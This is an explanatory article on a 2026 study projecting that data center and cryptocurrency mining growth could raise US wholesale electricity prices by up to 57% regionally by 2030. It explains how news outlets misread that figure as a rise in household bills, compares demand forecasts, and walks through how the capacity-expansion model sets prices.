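# Could data centers raise US electricity bills 57% by 2030? The 2026 study and the evidence around it

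## What did the study report, and what did the headlines say?

Growth in data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the wholesale price of electricity by up to 57% in some regions of the United States by 2030, and by 6% to 29% on average nationally, compared with a 2030 in which data centers do not grow. The wholesale price is what power plants earn for bulk electricity, before delivery and other utility costs. These estimates come from "Power System Costs and Emissions from Data Center and Cryptocurrency Mining Expansion...", a paper that Jeremiah Johnson of North Carolina State University and six colleagues published in *Environmental Research Letters* on 12 May 2026. By 20 May, news sites were telling readers that their electric bills could rise 57%, a different claim that the study does not support.

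Data centers are buildings full of computers that run online services, from video streaming to artificial intelligence (AI). The researchers counted their electricity demand together with that of cryptocurrency miners, who run large banks of computers to earn digital coins. Americans' electricity use had been roughly flat for almost 20 years before these users began to push it up, Johnson said in NC State's press release, *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills*. Johnson's co-authors are Anderson de Queiroz of NC State, Joseph DeCarolis and Paulina Jaramillo of Carnegie Mellon University, Michael Blackhurst of the University of Pittsburgh, Daniel Posen of the University of Toronto and Cameron Wade of Sutubra Research. The team estimated how much power data centers and miners would need through 2030, then used a computer model to find the cheapest way to build and run the power system, hour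 by hour, in 26 regions covering the lower 48 states.

The increase reported in the abstract is in "demand-weighted locational marginal prices". A locational marginal price is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (1,000 of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill) at a given place and hour. Demand-weighting counts prices more heavily at the hours and places where people use more power. Suppose a region uses 100 megawatt-hours in one hour at $30 each, and 300 in the next at $50. The plain average is $40, but the demand-weighted average is $45 because customers used three quarters of the power at the higher price. Neither average includes the cost of the poles and wires on a customer's street.

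The 57% in the headlines is the highest regional result. Across the country, the average increase ranges from 6% to 29% in the scenarios the researchers modeled, depending on such things as the price of natural gas and federal support for renewable energy. The researchers also found that the added demand could raise the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions by up to 28%.

### What changed in the press

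ConsumerAffairs, a consumer news and review site, reported on 20 May that "electricity bills could rise as much as 57% by 2030" as utilities expand generation and transmission for data centers. That sentence differs from the 2026 study in three ways.

It presents a wholesale price as a retail price, which is what a customer pays per kilowatt-hour, including delivery and all other charges. ConsumerAffairs adds to the confusion by describing how utilities spend billions on plants, substations and transmission lines and recover the money from households. Utilities do recover such spending through rates, but a percentage change in locational marginal prices doesn't measure how much they recover.

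It also presents the figure for the worst region as if it applied to the whole country. ConsumerAffairs mentioned Virginia and Texas as places where utilities face unprecedented requests for new connections. But it did not tie the 57% to any region or give the national range, so a reader in Oregon or Kansas would have had no reason to think the figure was for another region.

The last change is in the baseline. The researchers compared 2030 with and without growth in data centers, but a reader who learns that bills could rise 57% by 2030 will assume the increase is from today's bill. The two can differ a good deal. In a hypothetical region, the wholesale price today is $40 per megawatt-hour. If it would have fallen to $35 by 2030 without new data centers, a 57% increase over that no-growth price brings it to about $55, which is 37% above today's price. If gas prices or other costs would have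 raised it to $50 anyway, the same 57% increase brings it to $78.50, nearly double today's price, and data centers would account for only part of the rise. The percentage therefore can't be used to forecast a bill, or even a wholesale price, without an estimate of the no-growth price in 2030.

Reporters had some excuse for missing this. The abstract mentions the "future with no data center growth" in its sentence on emissions but leaves it implicit in its sentence on prices. The press release does the same, and in one place it describes emissions increasing by up to 28% "over the next three and a half years", as though the figure were a change over time. The university also put "power bills" in the release's title. A version on AlphaGalileo, a service that distributes research news, has a calmer title that also uses the phrase, *New Study Looks at the Impact of Data Centers on Power Bills*.

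In an interview with Fortune, Johnson also spoke of a "local increase in power bills" near large data centers. He was right about the direction, since utilities and retail suppliers do pass wholesale costs on, but it is a mistake to apply the 57% figure to bills.

In Fortune, Bove (2026), in *Americans’ AI hate wave might just be gathering steam*, reported that the national average wholesale cost could rise by 6% to 29%, and generation costs in Virginia by up to 57%. Other outlets qualified the 57% figure in the text but not in their headlines or summaries. The body of TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* refers to wholesale costs in the most extreme regional cases, but the summary at the top has "57% price hikes in energy bills", and a subheading gives the national increase as 29%, omitting the low estimate of 6%. At Gadget Review, Freiberger's *Your Electric Bill Could Jump 57% by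 2030* mentions "some regions" and the national range in the first paragraph, but not in the headline. Gülen (2026), at Dataconomy, used the vaguer "power costs" in the headline and also mentioned the regional limit only in the text.

Freiberger's headline also mentions only "AI's Energy Hunger" as the cause, but the result covers every kind of data center and cryptocurrency mining too. TechRadar made a different mistake with the fuel figures, reporting that as much as 90% of the country's energy would come from natural gas and coal. Bove and Freiberger both took those shares to describe the additional electricity for new data centers. Their reading is much more likely, because gas supplied 41% of US generation and coal 17% in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), and no power system changes that much in four years.

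Six of the study's seven authors had an earlier projection misreported in the same way. Their June 2025 white paper projected that data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise average US generation costs by 8% by 2030. Carnegie Mellon's summary, *data center growth could increase electricity bills*, by Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues, refers to "generation costs" in its first sentence but "bills" in its heading. Two months later, Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025) gave the 8% as an increase in electricity bills. Few people would have noticed the mistake at 8%, but it matters more at 57% because a rise in bills that large would change household budgets.

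### From the power plant to the retail price

Wholesale and retail electricity prices use different units, and forecasters discuss both power and energy. A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses electricity, while a watt-hour measures energy, the amount it uses over time. EIA's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh), in five hours. Households pay by the kilowatt-hour, but wholesale traders price power by the megawatt-hour, so $40 per megawatt-hour equals 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

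It is convenient to measure the power of large plants and data centers in gigawatts (billions of watts) and a country's energy in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). US power plants generated about 4,429 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the EIA. A data center campus that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, or about 0.2% of that total.

The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026) describes three distinct but interrelated systems that supply customers with electricity. In the generation system, power plants produce the electricity. The transmission system carries it over long distances at high voltage, which keeps the loss of power along the way small. Near the customers, transformers in substations lower the voltage, and the local lines of the distribution system deliver the power to homes and businesses. A locational marginal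 price reflects the cost of generation and the limits of the transmission lines, while a retail price has to cover the cost of all three systems, plus taxes and fees.

EIA calculates the average retail price by dividing utilities' revenue from customers by the electricity they sell. EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices* gives a 2025 average of 13.63 cents per kilowatt-hour across all customers, with households paying 17.30 cents and industrial customers 8.62. Factories take large amounts of power at high voltage and need little of the local network, so EIA describes the industrial price as generally close to the wholesale price. Much of the difference between the household and industrial prices is the cost of delivering power to homes.

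Generation is still the largest part of the price. The American Public Power Association, the trade group for community-owned utilities, puts the average split at 58% for generation, 13% for transmission and 29% for distribution, with wide variation between utilities. The cost of delivery has been growing. EIA found that it rose from 2.2 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation between 2006 and 2016, roughly offsetting a fall in the cost of generation. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review from Columbia University's energy policy center, reports that yearly investment in local distribution networks rose 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. It attributes the increase to replacing old equipment, hardening the network against extreme weather and connecting renewable sources. Retail prices can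 therefore rise while wholesale prices stay flat, and a jump in the wholesale price causes a smaller percentage change in the bill.

### Two ways of setting the price of power

How much smaller depends partly on who owns the power plants. In the traditional arrangement, one company owns the plants, the transmission lines and the local network, and sells to every customer in its territory. Competition cannot hold down its prices, so a state utility commission does. The commission holds a proceeding called a rate case, in which it works out the company's rate base: the value of the plants, lines and other equipment in service, minus accumulated depreciation. As Rivera Rivota and colleagues lay out the calculation, the company may then collect

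allowed revenue = (rate base × allowed rate of return) + operating expenses

where operating expenses include fuel, maintenance and taxes. The commission divides the total among households, businesses and industry, usually through a fixed monthly charge and a charge per kilowatt-hour.

For example, a utility with a rate base of $10 billion, an allowed return of 7% and operating expenses of $1.5 billion a year may collect $2.2 billion a year. If it sells 20 terawatt-hours, customers pay an average of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it then builds a $1 billion plant to serve a new data center, the return on that plant adds $70 million a year, before fuel and other running costs. The effect on prices depends on how much more electricity the utility sells and which customers the commission requires to pay for the plant. If the data center buys enough power at a high enough rate, other customers'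 prices can fall. In this system, customers pay the average cost of the utility's own plants, old and new, rather than a price set by the cost of the next megawatt-hour.

Other states have separated power plants from the wires. Independent companies own the plants and compete to sell their output in a wholesale market run by a grid operator. Each company submits a bid that reflects what it costs to produce a megawatt-hour. The operator accepts the cheapest bids first until supply meets demand. The bid from the last plant needed sets the price, and every plant running in that hour receives that price, including those that bid far less.

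A simplified example shows how one data center can sharply raise the price of electricity. Suppose wind and nuclear plants offer 400 megawatts at $5 per megawatt-hour, gas plants offer 400 at $30, and an old coal plant offers 200 at $45. When customers need 780 megawatts, gas is the last fuel needed and everyone pays $30. A new data center then adds 100 megawatts of demand. The cheaper plants can supply only 800, so the operator needs the coal plant too, and the price of all 880 megawatts rises to $45. A 13% increase in demand has raised the price by 50%. The existing customers use the same amount of electricity as before but now pay $35,100 for the hour instead of $23,400, and most of the extra money goes to plants whose costs have not changed. If demand had been 600 megawatts when a data center of the same size connected, the price would have stayed at $30.

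The 57% figure is based on this kind of price, which few households pay directly. Most pay a rate based on the average cost over a season, according to EIA, so they do not see the hourly swings. EIA also notes that the generation part of retail prices tends to follow changes in the wholesale price of fuels such as gas and coal after a delay that depends on customers' contracts.

Many Americans live under a mixture of the two systems. Even where power plants compete, the local network is a monopoly, and a commission sets what its owner may charge. Some utilities own regulated plants and also trade in a grid operator's market. If a supplier buys all its power in the market, its customers end up paying more or less all of any lasting rise in the wholesale price, through the generation part of their bills, as old contracts run out. A utility that generates most of its own power buys only the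 rest in the market, so its customers' bills change mainly with the cost of its fuel and of whatever it builds next.

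## How much electricity does the study expect data centers to use in 2030?

In the 2026 study, prices rise when demand exceeds what the cheaper plants can supply, so the study's most important input is probably how much electricity data centers and cryptocurrency miners will use in 2030. Data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of US consumption, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). That figure excludes cryptocurrency.

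TechRadar reported that the study puts data centers' share of US electricity use at up to 20% by 2030, and Freiberger wrote that this figure includes cryptocurrency mining. If the United States used 5,000 TWh a year, somewhat more than it does now, 20% would be 1,000 TWh. Neither article gives the study's low case, and the abstract and NC State's press release contain no demand figures.

### A curve that levels off

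In the 2025 white paper *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers and Cryptocurrency Mining*, Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues projected demand by fitting a logistic curve to Berkeley Lab's estimates and projections for 2014 to 2028. This S-shaped curve starts out looking like compound growth, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. For data centers, the team assumed a growth rate of 23% a year and a ceiling of 1,200 TWh.

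The growth in any year is the full rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still unused. At 176 TWh, data centers have used up about 15% of the ceiling, so demand grows at 85% of the full rate, or nearly 20% a year. By the time it reaches 600 TWh, half the ceiling, growth has slowed to 11.5%. The formula for demand *t* years after the start is

demand = ceiling ÷ (1 + A × e^(−rt)), where A = (ceiling − starting demand) ÷ starting demand

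If the curve starts at 176 TWh in 2023, A is 1,024 ÷ 176, or 5.82. If the 23% is a continuous rate, *r* is 0.23 and demand reaches about 555 TWh in 2030. If it means 23% from one year to the next, *r* is 0.207 (the natural logarithm of 1.23) and demand reaches about 507 TWh. The white paper doesn't specify which. The team's own figure for 2030 may differ a little from both, because a fitted curve may not pass exactly through the 2023 estimate.

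Both versions of the curve agree with the data behind it. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025) gave the laboratory's range for 2028 as 325 to 580 TWh, and the two versions pass through 391 and 422 TWh that year.

The ceiling of 1,200 TWh is harder to defend. The white paper gives no reason for choosing it, and it is hard to estimate where an S-curve will flatten using data from its early, steep part. Without a ceiling, growth of 23% a year would take demand to about 750 TWh by 2030, roughly 200 TWh or more above the projection. Doubling the ceiling to 2,400 TWh would raise the 2030 figure by about 100 to 125 TWh.

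Cryptocurrency mining has its own curve, with growth of 30% a year and a ceiling of 600 TWh. The white paper doesn't give the curve's starting value, which strongly affects the result. If miners had used 50 TWh in 2023, their use would reach between 220 and 255 TWh in 2030. Nobody has a good count of how much electricity miners use. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists better tracking of existing and proposed mining operations as an option for policymakers.

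The team then divided the national totals among regions, using state-level data on consumption and capacity and projections for individual parts of the grid. It assigned an additional 100 TWh by 2030 to Central and Northern Virginia alone.

It is unclear whether the 2026 study kept this method. In its release, NC State says only that the researchers "drew on recent research" to estimate demand. Bove describes several scenarios based on existing forecasts, and TechRadar mentions historical trends and growth scenarios. Either a logistic curve or a set of borrowed forecasts would fit both descriptions. Bove also quotes the study's figures for data centers' share of US electricity, which rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. The 2023 figure matches Berkeley Lab's estimate, so the study probably starts from the same data as the white paper.

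But its high case must use larger inputs if the press reports are right about the 20%. The old curve puts data centers at 507 to 555 TWh. To bring the total to 1,000 TWh, miners would have to use another 445 to 493 TWh, which is most of the way to their ceiling and more than twice what data centers used in 2023. The researchers are much more likely to have raised their projection for data centers, as nearly every other forecaster has done since 2024.

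### What other forecasters expect

Berkeley Lab published a new forecast on 18 June 2026, five weeks after the study came out. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, excluding cryptocurrency. They start with past and expected shipments of servers and chips, estimate how much electricity each type of machine uses in a year, and add the electricity for cooling and other building systems. Their forecast implies average growth of about 22% a year from 2024, compared with 16% to 18% a year from 2023 on the white paper's curve.

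Smith and colleagues also set all the uncertain inputs to their lowest values together, then all to their highest, which gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3%. They call this a stress test because the inputs are unlikely to all reach the same extreme.

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that utilities largely fund, starts from construction projects instead. The three scenarios differ in how many of the projects are running by 2030:

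- In the low scenario, developers finish most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Data centers then use 9% of US electricity.
- In the medium scenario, they finish everything under construction, three quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning, and the share is 13%.
- In the high scenario, they finish everything under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of the early plans, and the share is 17%.

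In energy terms, the range is roughly 380 to 790 TWh. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues write in *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's short brief on the same work, that these figures include cryptocurrency mining, unlike Berkeley Lab's. The brief also projects that data centers will use 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. That 57% is a share of consumption and is unrelated to the price increase in the headlines.

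*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects that data centers will need the equivalent of 10% of US power generation in 2030 in its baseline, and 14% in its high case, where their demand grows at a 30% faster annual rate. These would be slightly larger shares of consumption, because some electricity is lost between power plants and customers.

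Percentages can also mislead because forecasters divide by different national totals. Berkeley Lab's highest figure, 843 TWh, is 15.3% of US electricity, while EPRI's highest, 790 TWh, is 17%. Berkeley Lab uses a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. That forecast implies that electricity use outside data centers will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030, for a national total of about 5,500 TWh. EPRI's high scenario implies a total of about 4,650 TWh. The 20% in press reports of the 2026 study would be about 930 TWh on EPRI's total and 1,100 TWh on Berkeley Lab's.

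| Forecast for 2030 | Demand (TWh) | Share of US electricity | Cryptocurrency mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wade and colleagues, data center curve | about 507 or 555 | 10% or 11% of a 5,000 TWh total | Separate curve |
| Smith and colleagues | 649 (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5%–15.3%) | Excluded |
| EPRI | 380–790 | 9%–17% | Included |
| Rhodium Group | about 440 or 620 at 2025 generation | 10% or 14% of generation | Not specified |
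| 2026 study, high case in press reports | about 930–1,100 | up to 20% | Included |

### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters can count requests for power, construction projects or computer chips. Requests for power give the least reliable total because a developer that wants to open one campus quickly may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever it can get power first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Powering Data Centers with Clean Energy Could Avoid Trillions* argues that many proposals are redundant in this way, and that utilities have an incentive to overestimate demand because they earn a return on what they build. The Union of Concerned Scientists is an advocacy group that favors renewable energy, but Rhodium Group also finds that forecasts based on connection requests are too high.

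The error can be large. If a company asks three utilities for one gigawatt each, then builds a single campus that draws half of its connection capacity on average, the campus will use 4.4 TWh a year. A forecast that adds up the requests and assumes every site runs at full power would predict 26 TWh.

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers currently use around 50% of their connection capacity, because they reserve extra power for backup and maintenance, though they note that good data are scarce. At that rate, their figure of 649 TWh would require 148 gigawatts of connections. Many operators are trying to use their connections more fully, and if they succeed, the same 148 gigawatts could carry much more energy.

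EPRI discounts early-stage projects to account for speculative ones. It also warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of demand, because new sites take several years to reach full operation and their peak demand is usually well below the stated maximum. In EPRI's high scenario, data centers have 132 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2030. That equipment would use 1,156 TWh a year if it ran continuously, before counting cooling, but EPRI estimates that data centers would use 790 TWh in total, including cooling.

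Counting chips avoids duplicates, since a company does not buy the same chip for three different sites. Smith and colleagues use market data in which US shipments of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI computing, grow from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. But chip forecasts have changed a lot too. Some recent forecasts of 2030 shipments are as little as half the size of earlier ones, even though expected revenue has gone up, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. Orders are a reliable guide for only six months to two years ahead. The data also count some custom chips as US shipments even though their owners may install them abroad. Smith and colleagues estimate that demand will reach 649 TWh in 2030. Their estimate falls to 578 TWh if accelerator shipments are 15% lower, and to 590 TWh if each accelerator stays in service for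 four years instead of five.

How heavily servers are used matters more than either of these. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests to AI models run at 20% of their computing capability in 2030, and that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. Raising both figures to 30%, with the same number of chips, increases national demand by more than a fifth, to 782 TWh.

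These choices can lead to different forecasts even when the methods are similar. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, projected about 430 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues describe its method as broadly consistent with their own. They attribute the gap of more than 200 TWh to how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about chip shipments.

Better efficiency could reduce demand, but probably not by much before 2030. EPRI expects chips and software to keep improving, but says cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, especially for images, video and AI agents. New equipment also takes time to spread. Tom Wilson of EPRI, quoted in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, said a much more efficient server would have to "scale up really rapidly" to make much difference through 2028.

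A forecast of total data center consumption can overstate the demand that affects wholesale prices, because it can include electricity generated on site. EPRI counts a data center's electricity the same way whether it comes from the grid or from gas turbines next door, and some data centers may never connect to the grid. Their consumption belongs in a national total, but it does not force a grid operator to call on a more expensive plant. These data centers do still compete with utilities for equipment and fuel.

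### Is 20% too high?

The 20% case is higher than the upper end of all three forecasts. Cryptocurrency accounts for some of the difference from Berkeley Lab. If data centers used 843 TWh, as in the laboratory's stress test, miners would need to use about 90 to 260 TWh to bring the total to between 930 and 1,100 TWh. That is possible, but it would also require rapid growth in mining. EPRI's forecast includes mining, and its upper figure is only 17%, the same as the one Bove quotes from the research firm S&P Global. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that a research firm that had just raised its forecast by 83% expects data centers to reach a fifth of US power five years later than in the study's high case.

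The rapid rise in forecasts is a reason not to dismiss the case. EPRI's current projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because announced projects and construction have surged. Estimates of actual consumption are less alarming. Smith and colleagues' revised estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, at the low end of the range the laboratory had published before, partly because companies had received fewer chips than earlier data indicated.

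A projection of about 500 to 550 TWh, like the one from the white paper's curve, would now be somewhat cautious for data centers alone. It is close to the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range and well below its central estimate. The 20% case is better read as an upper limit, for a future in which developers complete nearly everything they have planned and miners expand too. The largest price increases are much less likely if they occur only in that case than if more moderate growth also produces them.

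## How does the model turn extra demand into a higher price?

The researchers turned their demand projections into prices with a capacity-expansion model, a program that looks for the cheapest set of power plants and power lines to build and run. It calculates prices from how the total cost of the cheapest plan changes with demand, rather than by simulating traders or an auction.

### What goes into the model

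NC State describes the program as an energy system optimization model but doesn't name the software. It is probably Temoa (Tools for Energy Model Optimization and Analysis), the open-source program that Wade and colleagues used for the 2025 white paper. DeCarolis, who co-wrote both papers, helped develop it. According to the project's website, Temoa represents an energy system as a network of technologies that turn raw fuels into the energy people use, each with its own cost, efficiency and emissions.

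For its settings, the white paper refers readers to *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison* (Schivley, Barone and colleagues, 2024), which ran Temoa and three similar programs on the same data. Wade and Blackhurst also worked on it. The team may have changed some settings for the 2026 study, but the 26 regions and the hourly detail match.

The regions are groups of the smaller areas in the US Environmental Protection Agency's power model. *Optimal transmission expansion modestly reduces decarbonization costs of U.S. electricity* (2024), which uses the same data tool, explains that this grouping corresponds to the regions for which the EIA publishes construction costs. Each region starts with its existing plants. Schivley and colleagues grouped the fossil-fuel plants by fuel efficiency and maintenance cost.

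The program can then add gas plants (with or without carbon capture), nuclear plants, wind and solar farms, batteries, hydrogen turbines, and transmission lines between regions. Most fuel prices come from the EIA's long-term outlook, and most equipment costs come from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Schivley and colleagues assumed that investors need a 5% return on every kind of plant. Wind and solar output is based on a full year of hourly weather data.

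The model represents laws as either limits or changes in cost. For example, a state's renewable energy standard sets a minimum for clean generation, while a tax credit makes a wind farm cheaper. The white paper assumed that the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law, would continue. Congress has since rolled back much of that law, and Evolved Energy Research's *the grid under pressure* warned that the white paper's 8% national increase might therefore be much too low. Wade now works at that firm. The 2026 study treats the return of federal incentives as a separate scenario, so its main scenarios evidently leave them out.

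### The calculation

In simplified form, the program looks for the plan that minimizes

total yearly cost = Σ i·N + Σ f·(E + N) + Σ c·G

The first sum is investment. *N* is the new capacity of each type in each region, and *i* is the yearly payment on one unit of it, much like a mortgage payment. The second sum is upkeep, where *E* is existing capacity and *f* is the yearly cost of staffing and maintaining each unit. The third is fuel and other running costs: *G* is the electricity that each type of plant generates in each hour, and *c* is its cost per megawatt-hour. The plan also has to obey these limits:

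- In every region and every hour, generation plus imports minus exports must equal demand.
- No plant can generate more than its capacity, and the weather reduces that limit for wind and solar.
- No line between regions can carry more than its existing capacity plus whatever the plan adds.

A battery counts as demand while it charges and as generation while it discharges. All the costs and limits are proportional to the quantities, which makes the problem a linear program, a type that computers can solve even when it is very large. Schivley and colleagues' main set-up has 26 regions and 52 full weeks of hours. Supply has to match demand in every region and every hour, which is 227,136 times for a single year.

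The program selects plants and lines together, so extra demand can change what gets built, not just how much. *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) shows this on a small test grid. Without data centers, the cheapest plan adds only one transmission line, for $85 million. With them, it adds only a 400-megawatt gas plant, for $368 million. The total cost rises by 62%, from $2.9 billion to $4.7 billion. Construction accounts for about a sixth of the increase, and the rest comes from running the plants.

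### Where the price comes from

Economists call the cost of tightening a limit by one unit its shadow price. For the first limit in the list, it is

λ(r,h) = increase in the minimum total cost ÷ increase in demand in region r and hour h

This is the model's locational marginal price, in dollars per megawatt-hour. *Price formation without fuel costs* (2024) shows that in the simplest case, when a plant is running with capacity to spare, the price equals that plant's running cost. A competitive auction would give the same result.

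Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts (GW) of wind and nuclear plants that cost $5 per megawatt-hour to run, 8 GW of gas plants at $30, and 4 GW of coal plants at $42. At 17 GW of demand, gas sets the price at $30. If new data centers raise demand by 18%, to 20 GW, the gas plants reach capacity and coal sets the price at $42, a 40% increase.

The cost gap between the two fuels matters as much as the amount of new demand. If gas were more expensive and those plants cost $40 to run, the same data centers would raise the price by only 5%. This is one way the price of natural gas can greatly affect the study's percentages.

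The yearly figure is the demand-weighted average of these hourly prices:

average price = Σ λ(r,h)·D(r,h) ÷ Σ D(r,h)

*D* is demand. The sums cover every hour of the year in one region, or every hour in every region for the national average.

New data centers can change the weights in the average as well as the prices. Suppose two regions both pay $30, and one uses 10 GW and the other 30 GW. Data centers add 10 GW to the smaller region and raise its price to $45. The average price is now $36, an increase of 20%. With the old weights, it would be $33.75, an increase of 12.5%. If the researchers weighted each scenario by its own demand, which is the usual method, part of the national increase comes from giving more weight to regions where power has become expensive.

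### When the price includes the cost of new plants

In the example, the price covers only fuel and other running costs because the region has enough plants. A capacity-expansion model can also add plants, and its prices sometimes include the cost of building them. *Analysis of short-run and long-run marginal costs of generation* (2024) defines the shadow price in such a model as the cost of one more unit of electricity, counting both operation and investment.

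Suppose a new gas plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run, plus $150,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity to build and maintain. While coal sets the price at $42, the plant would earn $12 per megawatt-hour above its running cost. Even if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year, it would earn only $105,120 per megawatt, less than the $150,000 needed. The cheapest plan is therefore to build nothing and burn more coal. Likewise, in their 2025 results, Wade and colleagues found that old coal plants are expensive to run, but that in the short term using them costs less than building new gas or nuclear plants.

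Once demand exceeds the region's 22 GW of existing capacity, the plan has to include a new plant. If demand is that high around the clock, the price rises to $47.12, which is the new plant's running cost of $30 plus its $150,000 fixed cost spread over every hour of the year.

If demand instead exceeds 22 GW for only 2,000 hours a year, coal sets the price the rest of the time, and the new plant earns $81,120 in those hours. It has to recover the remaining $68,880 at the peak, which brings the peak price to $64.44. A data center that runs day and night spreads the cost of a new plant over many hours, but it can make the peak hours very expensive if it adds to a summer peak that already strains the system.

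Keeping an old plant open costs money too. In Schivley and colleagues' main set-up, plants close at a fixed age regardless of demand. In an alternative set-up, a plant closes when its revenue no longer covers its fuel and upkeep. The white paper probably used something like the alternative, because it found that data centers would keep more than 25 GW of coal plants open, which could not happen if every plant had a fixed closing date.

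When plants can close early, prices have to cover upkeep as well as fuel to keep them open. If the coal plants in the example cost $40,000 a year per megawatt to keep open, they need an average of $46.57 per megawatt-hour when running around the clock. That is just below the $47.12 for new gas, so a small change in either plant's costs could make new gas cheaper. Schivley and colleagues found that the retirement rule affected their results more than any other setting they tested. Under current policies, about half of the country's coal capacity closed immediately when the program could retire plants early.

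Many real grid operators, including PJM, pay for some of these fixed costs through a capacity market, an auction that pays plants to be available in a future year. Schivley and colleagues' set-up has no such payments and no reserve requirement, only a penalty of $5,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand. Plants therefore have to recover their fixed costs through hourly prices, sometimes in very few hours. If demand were constant, ten hours a year at $5,000 per megawatt-hour would raise an average price of $40 by about $5.70, or 14%. If the 2026 study uses the same set-up, its prices are not directly comparable with PJM's energy prices, which leave out capacity payments.

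### Marginal price and average cost

In the example with 17 and 20 GW of demand, the marginal price rises much faster than the average cost of producing electricity:

| | 17 GW | 20 GW | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal price per megawatt-hour | $30 | $42 | 40% |
| Average production cost per megawatt-hour | $15.29 | $18.70 | 22% |
| Total production cost for one hour | $260,000 | $374,000 | 44% |
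| Total payments at the marginal price | $510,000 | $840,000 | 65% |

The average cost rises by only about half as much as the price because the first 17 GW cost the same to produce as before. The last 3 GW cost more, an average of $38 per megawatt-hour. The total cost rises by 44%, but much of that pays for the extra electricity.

If a regulated utility owns all its plants, the 40% would greatly overstate the increase in the cost of supplying its customers. But customers who buy all their power in a competitive market do pay the 40% increase. In the example, their payments rise by $330,000 an hour while production costs rise by $114,000. The other $216,000 goes to the plants' owners, who can use it to cover fixed costs or keep it as profit.

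The marginal price can also rise by less than the average production cost. If demand in the same region grew from 12 GW to 17 GW, the price would stay at $30 because gas would set it throughout. But the average production cost would rise 67%, from $9.17 to $15.29, because gas would supply a much larger share of the electricity. A region with only a small price increase in the study could therefore still see its utilities spend much more on fuel.

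The white paper's 8% is also an increase in marginal costs, so neither that figure nor the 57% measures how much more the country would spend on electricity.

### What the model leaves out

Most of the omissions probably make the modeled increase in wholesale prices too small. The main exception is the assumption that data centers use the same amount of power at almost any price, which probably makes the increase too large. An assumption changes the percentage increase only if it changes prices in the growth and no-growth cases by different proportions. If it raised every price in both cases by a tenth, the percentage would stay the same.

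**Foresight.** Schivley and colleagues' main set-up plans one period at a time, without considering later ones. Within each period, it fits the plan exactly to demand in the final year. Plants for the 2028 to 2030 period are therefore sized for 2030, as though utilities and investors knew years in advance how many data centers would open. If they underestimate growth, there will be too few plants, and prices will rise more than the model projects. If they overestimate it, the extra plants will hold wholesale prices down, but customers of regulated utilities may still have to pay for them. For 2030, a shortage seems more likely because demand is growing so quickly.

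Some models also take later periods into account. *The basic structure of the core TIMES model*, from the documentation of a similar program, calls this perfect foresight, meaning that every investment decision is made with full knowledge of future events. Schivley and colleagues tried a version of it and found that less wind and solar capacity was built in the early years, because it would be cheaper to build later. But they had to use fewer weeks of weather data to fit the larger problem into a computer's memory, and the resulting plans were often no cheaper. It is unclear how foresight beyond 2030 would change the 2030 price increase.

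A data center can connect to the grid in 18 to 24 months, but approval for a new power plant takes three to five years, according to Wade and colleagues. Haley and Walter, in *U.S. Data Center Emissions Through 2040*, report that new orders for gas turbines face three-year backlogs. A turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive around the end of 2029, leaving little time to install it before 2030.

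A model that allows unlimited construction would include plants that nobody could finish in time, so its prices would be too low. An earlier Temoa analysis, *US Energy-Related Greenhouse Gas Emissions in the Absence of Federal Climate Policy* (2019), describes an option for preventing this, which is to limit how quickly each technology expands. The white paper doesn't mention any such limits. But slow construction of plants and power lines can also delay data centers, which don't raise electricity prices while they wait for power.

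The model assumes perfect competition, in which every plant sells its power at cost. Real owners can sometimes ask for more, or hold back one plant to raise the price their other plants earn. This is easier when spare capacity is scarce, as it is when demand grows rapidly. The model therefore probably understates the price increase, though market monitors and bidding rules limit how much owners can charge.

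Schivley and colleagues assumed that plants never shut down for repairs. Their main set-up also ignores the cost of starting a plant and the time it needs to reach full power. These factors matter more when most plants are already running, so the estimated price increase is probably too small.

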